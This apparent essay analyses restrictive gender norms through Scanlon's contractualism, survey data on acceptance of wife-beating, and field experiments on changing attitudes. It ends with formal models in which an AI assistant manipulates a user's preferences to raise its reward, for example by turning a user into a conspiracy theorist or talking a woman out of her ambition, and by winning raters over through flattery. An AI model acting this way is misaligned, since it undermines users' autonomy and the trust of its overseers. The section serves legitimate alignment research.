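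Queueing passes easily. Suppose ten people reach a post office counter at about the same time, in an order that varies from day to day, and each takes three minutes to serve. Whatever the rule, one of them waits 27 minutes, one doesn't wait at all, and the average is 13.5 minutes. If they queue, each person's wait will average about 13.5 minutes over many visits. If they push, the strongest never waits and the frailest always waits 27 minutes. The strongest can complain that queueing makes him wait an average of 13.5 minutes longer. But the frailest has a stronger objection to pushing, because she would always wait twice as long as the average in a queue. She might still reject a queue that made no exception for people who can't stand that long.

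Funeral dress is more arbitrary. Mourners wear black in some countries and white in others, and either colour would do. But a guest who arrives in orange may hurt the family, and wearing a dark coat is little trouble for most people. Valentini's *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* explains that such a rule can bind even people who see no point in it, because we have a duty to respect other people's exercises of agency, if these are permissible and authentically theirs. Klosko's *Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* quotes a further condition, that respecting their commitments must not burden us too much. In an example from Nieswandt's *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024), an atheist dresses modestly in a religious building. She has a reason to cover her shoulders even though she doesn't share the worshippers' beliefs.

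The funeral rule would become objectionable if widows had to wear black for the rest of their lives and widowers for only a week. Wearing black would be no more arbitrary than before, but widows would bear a heavy burden that widowers did not.

The norm about wives' pay works in the same way. It limits what a wife may earn but not what her husband may. She can object that she loses income, savings of her own and perhaps a career only because she is the wife. The obvious alternative is to let each couple decide who earns what. A husband might object that he would feel humiliated, but much of the humiliation comes from other people holding him to the norm, and it would shrink if they stopped. Couples who like the traditional arrangement could keep it. They would lose only their neighbours' approval, so their objection is much weaker than the wife's.

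The norm burdens husbands too, since they have to provide, but that doesn't cancel the burden on wives. It gives husbands their own reason to object, as a man might if he would rather teach part-time and look after the children. The norm also gives wives a claim to support, but a rule that spouses should support each other would give them the same security without limiting their pay. Valentini's conditions don't justify the norm either. The woman's in-laws may be sincerely committed to it, but respecting their commitment would deprive her of a job.

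So a wife could reasonably reject the norm, though this depends on what counts as reasonable, a point on which critics have challenged Scanlon. A utilitarian might say it is unreasonable to reject any rule that produces the most happiness overall, even if one person suffers greatly under it. The believer might say that a properly ordered marriage is worth more than any salary, and that a wife who objects has forgotten this. Scanlon's method doesn't prove the believer wrong, but it does require her to offer more than the fact that her mother taught her so. She must give a reason that would matter to a wife who sees marriage differently.

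### The critic has a culture too

In the introduction to his 1994 anthology *Ideology*, Terry Eagleton argues that a critic can judge a culture from the inside by using its contradictions. Some philosophers object that judging a whole culture would require standing outside it, which nobody can do, but Eagleton calls this misguided. The woman's church may preach that nobody should bury her talents, and her employer may promote people on merit. A critic can then ask why a principle that people accept at work or in church should not apply at home. Haslanger calls this form of criticism "Why not here too!" It works less well in a culture with fewer contradictions, even though such a culture may be no fairer.

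The critic's own judgment may also be distorted. Buchanan and Levinson suggest studying people who saw past the ideologies of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. These "moral pioneers" tended to be socially influential, to care a great deal about being moral, and to be able to withstand losing friends and business partners over their views. Their example shows that people can see past a prevailing ideology, but it is less useful for identifying a moral pioneer today. Someone with mistaken moral views can have all these traits, and we call the abolitionists pioneers partly because we now agree with them. The people who design AI assistants are often comfortable and influential too, but that is not a good reason to trust their views on marriage.

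Outsiders also misread what a practice means to the people in it. Haslanger quotes Adam Smith's remark that in England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes, while in Scotland women of the lowest rank could go barefoot without disgrace. A visitor from Scotland might have mistaken an English washerwoman's shoes for a luxury and not seen what she would lose without them. Haslanger also notes that people develop skills, friendships and self-respect in roles that an unjust arrangement assigned to them. A mother who is good at raising girls to be ladies and boys to be gentlemen loses something if nobody values that skill any more. The Pirzadi women Narayan describes also had reasons for veiling that an outsider could easily miss.

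These are good reasons to find out more before judging. A contractualist needs to know what each person would gain or lose, and a critic who got the shoes wrong should correct her estimate and compare again. She has to get most of this information from the people who live with the norm, but they may disagree. Haslanger warns that some people in an unjust practice don't experience it as unjust and others feel only vaguely dissatisfied, so a critic can't simply go by what most of them say.

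### Agreement under unequal power

A wife with no income of her own may accept the norm because she depends on her husband's and can't risk falling out with him. In that case, her agreement proves little about the norm. Contractualists answer that only informed and unforced agreement counts. Real agreement is seldom like that, so they usually ask what people would agree to if they were informed and free to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest that AI systems could follow norms that people would agree on, not only those they have agreed on.

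But power can also affect the imagined agreement. One proposal is for an AI system to use virtual bargaining, which means working out what people would agree to if they could negotiate. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* describes this as closely mirroring Scanlon's test. In standard models of bargaining, however, the outcome depends on how each side would do without a deal. Suppose a couple has 100,000 a year to spend if they stay together, but apart he would have 60,000 and she would have 10,000. Staying together gains them 30,000, and if they split that gain equally, he gets 75,000 and she gets 25,000. If she would have so little on her own because she spent ten years obeying the norm, the imagined bargain treats the norm's effects as a fair starting point, so it can't show that the norm is fair. Under Scanlon's test, she could object to that starting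 point.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to exclude power by imagining an "ideal speech situation", in which people argue with nothing to obstruct or mislead them. Buchanan and Levinson describe his test for ideologies, which is that an ideology wrongs people if they would find it unacceptable under those conditions. But someone has to imagine what ideal speakers would say, and she may conclude that they would agree with her. Listening to real people is a useful check, provided we allow for the pressure they are under. If a wife depends on her husband, her acceptance of a norm is weak evidence that it is fair, while a complaint is stronger evidence that it isn't, because she took a risk in making it.

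### If moral views never converge

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the idea that with enough time, information and freedom from bias, rational people would all arrive at the same values. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge quilt of many colours instead of getting a clearer view of some deep truth. The patches are communities, held together by courts, conventions and habits of compromise. They think AI developers should stop looking for a single set of human values and ask how people who disagree can live together.

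They also doubt that people can tell important rules from silly ones, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. A guest who wears orange to a funeral and a man who jumps a queue get much the same looks. If they are right, a critic should be slow to conclude that a strange rule serves no purpose.

Leibo and colleagues defend widely shared procedures and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, but as practical protections for people who live together rather than as timeless truths. They also warn that the search for one correct set of values can become coercive, because it makes everyone who disagrees look irrational. That warning rightly applies to building an assistant that lectures its users about marriage.

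But a norm can be unjust even if disagreement about it lasts. People disagreed about slavery for centuries, and the slaves had a valid complaint the whole time. The quilt is also better suited to conflicts between communities, such as a religious baker refusing to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, than to conflicts inside one. The norm about wives' pay operates within one community, and often within one household. That household may be peaceful because the wife always gives way. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a society can be stable because some of its members are only acting as if they agreed, out of fear or habit. So peace alone can't be the standard, and we still need something like reasonable rejection to judge when keeping the peace burdens someone too heavily.

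Scanlon's test requires people to agree on which objections are serious, but not to share all their values. A Catholic and an atheist can agree that nobody should have to give up a career for being female, while disagreeing about almost everything else in marriage. But Leibo and colleagues may be right that some people will never agree on which objections are serious.

### An unjust norm and a willing follower

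Judging the norm avoids several problems with judging the woman. Both women in the promotion case are following the same rule, so the verdict on the rule is the same for both, and the assistant doesn't have to work out which of them it is talking to. One can object to a society that trains women to defer without calling the Deferential Wife incompetent. Judging the norm also helps with the question of whether growing up with it can itself be a bad condition, which Khader's definition left open. If wives could reasonably reject the norm, then growing up with it arguably can be a bad condition, even in a prosperous home.

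Judging the norm doesn't settle how to treat someone who endorses it. She may accept Scanlon's argument that other wives could reasonably reject the rule, but still want to live by it herself, just as a monk may give away everything he owns although it would be unjust to make everyone do so. Or she may reject the argument, and Haslanger accepts that a criticism can be justified without convincing everyone who understands it. Either way, a judgment against the norm gives the assistant no authority over her career, and turning down one job does little to impose the norm on anyone else. But that judgment does give the assistant a reason not to tell her that she is doing what a good wife should.

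The verdict on the norm matters much more if the request comes from somebody else. The husband might ask the assistant for a message that will persuade his wife to turn the job down, because he thinks a wife should not earn more than her husband. He would then be using the norm to burden her, and she could reasonably reject it. The assistant could offer to help him tell her honestly that he is worried, but it would have a good reason not to help him make her feel guilty for wanting the job.

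## What surveys and field experiments show about preferences under restrictive norms

Many wives accept a norm that limits their pay, though they could reasonably reject it. Researchers have to ask wives to learn how many accept such norms and how many would change their minds if they knew more. The largest surveys concern a harsher norm, that a husband may beat his wife.

### How many women say a husband may beat his wife

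In the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a long-running programme of household surveys in low- and middle-income countries, interviewers ask people aged 15 to 49 whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife if she burns the food, argues with him, goes out without telling him, neglects the children or refuses to have sex with him. Researchers usually count people as accepting the norm if they agree with at least one of these reasons, so a woman who agrees with only one counts the same as a woman who agrees with all five.

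Bergenfeld, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Global trends in men's and women's acceptance of intimate partner violence, 1999–2022*, combined these surveys with data from a similar programme that uses the same questions. Their data cover 4.37 million women in 83 countries and 1.22 million men in 57. The share of women who accepted such violence ranged from under 2% in Serbia in 2019 to 92% in Guinea in 2012. In most countries, more women than men accepted it. Armenia and Albania were the only two where men's acceptance was higher in every year.

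Recent national figures also vary widely. In The DHS Program's *Enquête Démographique et de Santé au Mali 2023–2024*, 69% of women and 40% of men accepted at least one reason for wife-beating. In its *2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey*, 22% of women did. Zambia Monitor's *One in three Zambian women, aged 15-49 justify wife-beating* reports 34% for women in Zambia's 2024 survey. Freddy's *Survey highlights need for rights education* reports 40% for women and 27% for men in Zimbabwe in 2023–24, but interviewers there offered six reasons, including infidelity.

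Measured acceptance of wife beating depends on how many reasons a survey counts. Gallup Pakistan Digital Analytics' *Pakistan has the highest rate of justifying wife beating* (2026) gives 41.6% for Pakistan, 38.3% for India and 13.8% for Bangladesh. But The News Minute's *A large number of Indians believe it's ok for husband to beat* gives 45.4% for Indian women, including those who accept a beating if the husband suspects his wife of being unfaithful or if she disrespects her in-laws. The standard DHS questions leave out infidelity, often the most widely accepted reason, so the usual figures are probably too low.

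### What a yes can mean

A woman who says yes may believe that a wife who neglects her children deserves a beating, or she may fear that her husband will hear about her answer. Or she may be describing how things work where she lives, as someone might say that a late tenant can expect eviction without approving of it. Baber made this last point about Nussbaum's cases. UNICEF's *Attitudes and social norms on violence* (2026) also warns against reading a yes as approval, and treats the answers as a sign of how far a society accepts the practice.

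On any of these readings, answering yes doesn't mean wanting to be beaten. Vasanti, who thought that her husband's beatings were bad but that women had to put up with them, might have answered either way. The interviewers also don't ask for reasons, and people can only agree, disagree or say they don't know.

Bergenfeld and colleagues note that the question's wording and preamble vary between countries, and that earlier research found that these differences explain a significant part of the variation in answers. Afrobarometer's *Violence against women is not uncommon. Here's one reason why* (2024) reports answers to a different question, whether a man may use physical force to discipline a wife who does something he doesn't approve of. On average, 31% of adults in 39 African countries said he sometimes or always may. In Guinea 67% did, and women were as likely as men to agree. The higher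 acceptance among women in most DHS countries may therefore depend partly on how interviewers ask the question.

The answers are also a poor guide to how much violence women suffer. In Gallup Pakistan's comparison, acceptance was slightly higher in Pakistan than in India, but 28.6% of women in India reported violence, compared with 23.0% in Pakistan. Some of that difference may come from how willing women are to tell an interviewer about violence.

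### Acceptance is falling

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2026), in *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence*, compared the first and last Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) in each country between 1999 and 2024. Among women who were or had been married, acceptance of partner violence fell in 44 of 47 countries, by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country that started at 40% would reach 14% in twenty years. Men's acceptance fell in 33 of 37 countries at almost the same rate. Even in Mali, where an earlier DHS survey found that 79% of women and 47% of men accepted such violence, both figures have since fallen.

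In 21 countries that researchers have followed since the start, the average fall in acceptance among women slowed from 1.8 points a year before 2011 to 0.9 afterwards. This may be partly because acceptance was already lower. Bergenfeld and colleagues measure the fall as a share of the previous year's level, and on that measure it was faster among women (6.8% a year) than among men (3.8%).

Bergenfeld and colleagues found that acceptance fell about equally fast among people over and under 25, which suggests that the change did not come mainly from young people replacing old ones. Vartanova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the timing. They found that acceptance tended to fall faster about four years after faster rises in the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Four years is too short for a new generation to grow up, so adults have probably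 changed their answers.

Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that people may only have become less willing to endorse beatings in public, without changing their minds in private. They add that the difference may not matter much in practice, because public disapproval also restrains husbands. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce violence, but the difference matters a great deal for the study of preferences, because a woman who has only learned what not to say to an interviewer still wants the same things as before.

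It is also unclear what caused the fall. Rising incomes and better schools may have changed people's values, or international organisations and the media may have spread the message that beating is wrong. Countries that get richer usually also get more televisions and aid workers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Researchers also disagree about whether falling acceptance goes with less violence. In Bergenfeld and colleagues' comparison, physical violence fell in countries where acceptance rose, and acceptance fell in countries where violence rose. Vartanova and colleagues found that across 32 countries the two tended to move in the same direction, as expected, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.35, so changes in acceptance account for only about an eighth of the variation in changes in reported violence, and the margin of error reached down to zero. Some women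 may become more willing to report beating as it loses acceptance, so reported violence could rise while actual violence falls.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system most?

Women's higher acceptance seems at first to support system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. They held that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, as well as to think well of themselves and their own group. *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* attributes this motive to needs for certainty, relief from distress and a view of the world that others share. For example, a low-paid cleaner may find it easier to believe that pay follows effort than to start every shift thinking she is being cheated.

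The theory's boldest claim is the status-legitimacy hypothesis, that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more than privileged people do. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* explains why this might happen. If a cleaner believes her society is fair, she may have to conclude that she deserves her wages, which makes it hard to think well of herself and her class. She may settle this conflict, which a rich man doesn't face, by defending the system even more firmly than he does. *The New State That We Are Building* describes evidence for this hypothesis as the theory's "litmus test". If the people who gain most from a system always defended it most, self-interest would be enough to explain their support.

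*How Do Russians Perceive and Justify the Status Quo* lists studies in which poor people, sexual minorities, migrants and overweight people had warmer attitudes towards a higher-status group than towards their own. But people can admire a higher-status group without thinking its advantages are fair. A poor person, for example, can admire the rich and still think the tax system is rigged in their favour.

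The larger tests have mostly gone against the hypothesis that lower-status people see the system as more legitimate. In 2013 the psychologist Mark Brandt examined surveys of about 150,000 people in the United States and around the world. On average, status had either almost no relation to perceived legitimacy or a positive one. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, with data from 12,788 people in 30 countries, found that people who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. *The Role of Income in System Justification* reports the same result from several cross-cultural studies that asked people to rate their own status, but suggests that these ratings may mislead because people tend to place themselves in the middle whatever their income.

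*Social position and economic system justification in Canada* proposes a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. It suggests that people accept the existing system by default and that doing badly in it usually makes them doubt it, but that they reject it only if they can bear the consequences. A domestic worker who tells her employer that the economy is unjust risks her job, while a lawyer who says so at dinner risks only an argument, so the worker has more reason to persuade herself that things are fair. This would explain why disadvantage goes with doubt in some places and with acceptance in others, but the hypothesis still needs testing.

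A woman who accepts a restrictive norm isn't necessarily rationalizing it. Some people do rationalize, but the evidence doesn't show that disadvantaged people generally do so more than others. The DHS answers also have other possible explanations. Bergenfeld and colleagues point out that female literacy is one of the strongest correlates of women's acceptance of beating, but not of men's. A woman who never went to school may have met fewer people who think differently.

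### When people are wrong about what others think

In some places, most people privately reject a norm, but it survives mainly because they believe that most others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. On a street of ten families, for example, eight might be happy for the wives to take jobs. But no wife has a job yet, so each family assumes that the other nine disapprove and keeps its own view quiet. Its silence makes the other families more confident in the same mistake.

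In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in groups of around thirty, and asked each man in private whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but most of them underestimated how many of the others had. The researchers then told some of the men, chosen at random, the true figure. Afterward, every man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had.

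Bursztyn and colleagues followed up about four months later. About 6% of men who hadn't heard the figure had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 16% of those who had heard it. For job interviews, the shares were about 1% and 6%. The evidence is stronger for these early steps than for wives getting jobs.

This is a large effect for one piece of information, but about two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. Some of the wives may not have wanted a job either, and the men's choices don't show what their wives preferred. A norm that restricts women can also depend on what their husbands believe about other husbands, and then correcting only the wives' beliefs might achieve little.

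Bursztyn and colleagues also ran an experiment with women, which is closer to the promotion case. A local company was recruiting for temporary survey work, which women could do from home or, for better pay, outside the home. When the researchers told some of the women how many men actually supported women working, more of them switched to the outside job. The offer and the women's upbringing were the same in both groups, so the difference in choices came from the new information about other people's views.

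How far the result extends is less clear. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. But their answers followed a markedly different pattern on three questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People can misjudge their neighbours' views on whether a woman may work, yet judge quite accurately their views on whether her children will suffer. The Institute for Gender and the Economy says in *Shaping gender norms* that researchers still need to find out whether correcting such misperceptions changes behaviour elsewhere as it did in Saudi Arabia.

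Telling people what others think can only help where they are mistaken about it. In Mali's survey, 80% of women and 72% of men said female genital cutting should continue. Unless many hid their views from the interviewers, there is no silent majority against the practice. In Nigeria, by contrast, 71% of women said it should stop. A Nigerian mother who believes all her neighbours approve of cutting is probably wrong, and it might help her to know that.

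### Lessons, films and television

Other programmes try to change people's own views of a norm. They are often run during adolescence because, as UNICEF Innocenti's *Adolescent programming to prevent violence* (2026) notes, expectations about how boys and girls should behave often become stronger then. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022) evaluated a programme in India in which pupils discussed gender equality in class for two and a half years. The trial compared schools that held the discussions with schools that didn't, and included 14,809 pupils who were about twelve at the start.

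The lessons made attitudes more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average pupil who took the lessons was more supportive of equality than about 57% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect. Dhar and colleagues also describe the effect as converting 16% of regressive attitudes, which left roughly five in six unchanged. The change was still there two years after the programme ended.

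Twelve-year-olds usually know which answer their teacher would like, so Dhar and colleagues also measured each pupil's tendency to give socially approved answers. Boys in particular reported more gender-equal behavior. But the evidence of change was weak on two measures of behavior with something at stake: whether girls applied for a college scholarship and whether pupils signed a petition against dowry. A pupil who sincerely changed her mind about dowry may still not want her name on a petition that her parents might see.

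In Sudan, Sonja Vogt, Charles Efferson and colleagues used films to change attitudes to genital cutting. They found that neighbouring families often disagreed about the practice. As Efferson explains in The Conversation's *In Sudan, movies made by researchers change the way people see*, one family may believe that Islam requires cutting while the family next door doesn't, or one may worry more about the health risks. An agency that persuades some families therefore can't count on social pressure to persuade the others. Some campaigners had expected that pressure to work once enough families stopped, since they thought families cut their daughters mainly because other families do.

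The researchers drew on this disagreement to make four versions of a feature film about an extended family. One version left out the cutting of girls. In the others, relatives argued about whether cutting was right, whether an uncut girl could find a husband, or both. Nature Asia describes two experiments in which people watched a randomly assigned version. The first had 189 participants, and the second had 7,729 from 122 communities. Afterwards, viewers took an implicit association test, which uses response speed to measure how closely people connect, for instance, uncut girls with good or bad qualities.

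The films about cutting improved attitudes towards uncut girls, and the version with both arguments had the most lasting effect. However, the researchers tested each viewer only once, either straight after the film or about a week later. They measured quick associations, which people can have without agreeing with them, and did not measure whether parents later cut their daughters. Nuffield College's *The Causes of and Remedies against Female Genital Cutting* lists long-term behaviour as a subject of continuing research, along with whether mistaken beliefs help keep the practice going.

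Television may have similar effects even when it isn't part of a campaign. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed people in rural India for three years while cable television was spreading. After cable arrived in a village, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. Jensen and Oster also found that more girls enrolled in school and that women had fewer children, mostly because they waited longer between births. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling.

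Nobody assigned cable to villages at random, so the villages that got it may already have been changing faster. Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends don't explain their results. It is harder for them to rule out that something else, such as a better road to the nearest town, arrived at the same time. As with the DHS, viewers might also have learned from television which opinions sound modern.

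These studies also bear on Colburn's worry about covert influence. The pupils in India knew they were discussing gender equality, and a girl who changed her mind could say what had persuaded her. A film influences people less openly. In the University of Zurich's *Genital Female Cutting*, Efferson says that entertainment can reach a wider audience than documentaries, which risk "preaching to the converted". Some viewers might have stayed away if they had known the film's purpose, but it showed relatives arguing on both sides, so viewers could still weigh the arguments. The film would fail Colburn's test only if its effect depended on viewers not knowing how it had influenced them.

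### Which preferences survive correction

In the Saudi experiment, nine more men in every hundred signed up their wives after hearing the true figure. Without it, at least those nine would have held back partly because they were mistaken about other men. But the experiment compares groups, so it can't identify which men these were. An assistant also can't tell from an average effect whether its user has made the same mistake.

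It would have to know whose opinion matters to her. Suppose three women want to decline the same promotion, and each expects other people to disapprove of a wife who earns more than her husband. One worries that her colleagues will gossip, another fears a quarrel at home, and the third believes in the norm herself.

| Why she would decline | If she learns that her colleagues don't mind | If she learns that her husband would be pleased |
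|---|---|---|
| She expects gossip at work | She may accept | She may still decline |
| She fears a quarrel with him | She will probably still decline | She may accept |
| She believes in the norm | She will probably still decline | She will probably still decline |

A national survey is not much help with either of these questions. The woman who fears a quarrel could have a husband who would mind, even if seven in ten husbands in her country wouldn't. She would learn more by asking him, provided it is safe. The Saudi men learned about the other men in the room, many of whom lived near them, which was much closer to what they needed to know than a national average.

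A preference can survive correction without being a woman's own, because her expectations about others may be right. A Malian mother who dislikes cutting may have her daughter cut because she expects other families to reject an uncut girl. She would learn from the survey that most women around her do want the practice to continue. Her decision would probably stay the same because her fear is accurate, even though she doesn't believe in the norm.

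To tell her apart from a mother who believes in cutting, we would have to ask each what she would do if nobody else minded whether her daughter was cut. This is close to Khader's question about better conditions and has the same weakness, since neither mother has lived in such a place. Still, the answer can show what kind of help would be useful. A mother who would gladly stop if others did needs other families to stop with her. Telling her more about the health risks may only make her feel worse about a decision she doesn't think she can change.

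### Why a changed preference need not be a better one

The Saudi correction led more wives to look for work because the men had underestimated support for it. If they had overestimated support, an equally accurate correction might have led fewer wives to look. Suppose another Malian mother thinks that only half the women in her country want cutting to continue, and is therefore inclined to spare her daughter. If a researcher tells her that the true figure is 80%, she will be better informed about other people's views, but she may decide to have her daughter cut, which would leave her daughter worse off.

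In the Ipsos survey, people in India were far more likely than people in the Netherlands to expect problems in a marriage if the wife earns more than her husband. An assistant that quotes the local figure to every woman considering a promotion may unintentionally encourage a Dutch woman to accept and an Indian woman to decline. Although the figures are accurate, neither woman would learn from them whether the norm is fair.

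Lessons can also work in either direction. If a school spent two and a half years teaching pupils that men should provide and women should obey, a researcher might find an effect of the same size that also lasted two years. A lasting effect shows that the pupils absorbed the lesson. The believer in the promotion case absorbed hers from her mother and has kept it for much longer.

Asking people who have experienced the different ways of living often fails to settle the matter, as Mali's survey shows. Of the women who had undergone genital cutting, 86% thought the practice should continue, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. The groups also differ in other ways. Cutting is nearly universal in some regions and rare in others, and 71% of the first group thought their religion required it, against 16% of the second. But each group mostly approves of the custom it grew up with, and no woman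 has grown up both ways. If a film or a school programme changed some women's opinion, they would probably approve of their new opinion as well.

Calling one of these changes an improvement therefore requires a standard from outside the experiment. For cutting, Nussbaum's list and Scanlon's test each provide one. A girl loses part of her body, usually before she is ten, and can't refuse. Her family may lose standing if they leave her uncut, which is a serious loss, but only because other families enforce the norm. The girl's objection is stronger, and would be just as strong if every woman in the country approved.

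The standard is harder to apply to the promotion. Suppose a school programme persuades one woman to take senior jobs, and a sermon persuades another to turn them down. If both are well paid, safe and free to change their minds, neither Nussbaum's list nor Scanlon's test gives a reason to call one choice better than the other.

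## Formal models of an AI that shapes the preferences it serves

The researchers in Riyadh changed what some couples did by telling husbands a single number. An assistant that talks with its user every day tells her far more, so it can't assume it observes her preferences without affecting them. Tomašev and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI systems changed people's views. People who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Brief AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

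Even asking people what they want can influence them. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were identical. In the promotion case, an assistant could ask the woman either whether she would like a 20% raise or whether she would be comfortable earning more than her husband. She might answer the two questions differently, even though both are about the same job.

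### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI's actions move the world from one state to another and a reward function scores each step. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function is supposed to represent what the person wants, and it normally stays fixed.

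Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their model has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether a woman has a job offer.
- Θ is the set of states of mind she could be in. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how she rates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
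- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as sending her a job advertisement.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and her from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give that step if she were in state of mind θ.

Because T covers her mind as well as the world, an action can change what she wants. The last part lets us score a step from a state of mind she isn't in, as when a sober man judges what he wants when drunk. If one policy scores best from every state of mind she could reach, the AI should follow it. Otherwise, someone has to choose which states of mind to use when adding up the scores.

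In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original preferences, each step of being left alone is worth 10 and each step of conspiracy theories is worth −100. Once he believes the theories, being left alone is worth −100 and seeing more theories is worth 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

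### When lowering someone's hopes pays

The same thing can happen less dramatically. Suppose a woman wants a senior job, and an assistant helps her look for two months. Senior jobs are scarce, so if the assistant searches for one, she is moderately satisfied and rates each month 6. The assistant could instead spend the first month sending her stories about exhausted managers. She would get less help and rate that month 4. By the second month she would want a quiet junior job, which is easy to find, and she would rate that month 10.

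Searching scores 6 + 6 = 12 and discouraging her scores 4 + 10 = 14, so an assistant that maximises the total will discourage her. By her original preferences, the junior job is worth only 1, so discouraging her scores only 4 + 1 = 5. The assistant changes her preferences without being told to, because people who want little are easier to satisfy, which is why Sen distrusted satisfaction as a measure of welfare.

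Whether the AI does better by discouraging her depends on how far ahead it plans. Over one month, discouraging her would score 4 points, against 6 otherwise. Over a year it would score 114, against 72, because it scores 2 points lower in the first month but 4 points higher in every later one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which the AI can change a person's state of mind but can't change it back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average long-run score afterward is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

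AI systems may still have good reason to plan for the long term. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose that headline, but planning further ahead may let it account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight alignment targets, which differ in which preferences they use to score a plan. To compare them on the job search, we need to know how each plan scores under the woman's changed preferences and what happens if the assistant does nothing. These scores are also invented.

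| Plan for the two months | By her original preferences | By her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Search for senior jobs | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Discourage her | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Do nothing | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Suppose also that she will keep her original preferences unless the assistant discourages her.

| Target | Preferences that score each month | Plan it selects |
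|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that month | Discourage her (14) |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Discourage her (16) |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Search (12) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had that month without the assistant | Search (12) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that month, but the assistant may not alter them | Search (12) |
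| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one month ahead | Search (6) |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Do nothing |

Final reward gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does, because it doesn't count what the person thought along the way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble final reward. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins the rater over by flattery can score well. But this comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and if each answer in a conversation counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

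Initial reward gives the right result in the job search because the woman started out ambitious. Suppose instead that a norm she grew up with had led her to want little, and that she became ambitious after meeting a woman who ran a department. An assistant that served her initial preferences would have a reason to talk her out of her ambition. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again later might not help, because by then the assistant may have persuaded her to want what she wanted at the start.

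An AI that maximizes initial reward can also push people towards lives they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that serves this ambition will urge him to write, and will keep urging him after he has come to hate it.

Natural shifts reward allows for people growing up and changing their minds. But Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had interfered, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. Natural shifts reward also treats life without the AI as a neutral standard, which it isn't for someone who lives under an oppressive norm. If her family and employer would have worn down her ambition without the AI, the AI would score her life by the preferences they left her with.

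Constrained real-time reward prevents manipulation by forbidding the AI from influencing preferences at all, which would also rule out much of what a good tutor or therapist does. Under this constraint, the AI does nothing in most of the examples. Myopic reward permits the misleading headline and makes the AI worse at anything that needs planning.

Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences. These could be a person's informed preferences. They could also be what the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. But a designer who had to choose for the believer in the promotion case would face the dispute between Christman, Hill and Nussbaum again.

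Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. In the job search, doing nothing scores 10 by both the woman's original preferences and her changed ones. Discouraging her scores only 5 by the original preferences, and searching scores only 6 by the changed ones, so both fail. The assistant therefore must not help her find the job she wants, because she would dislike that help if the assistant had first talked her out of wanting the job. That seems too cautious, since she will never have those changed preferences if the assistant helps her from the start.

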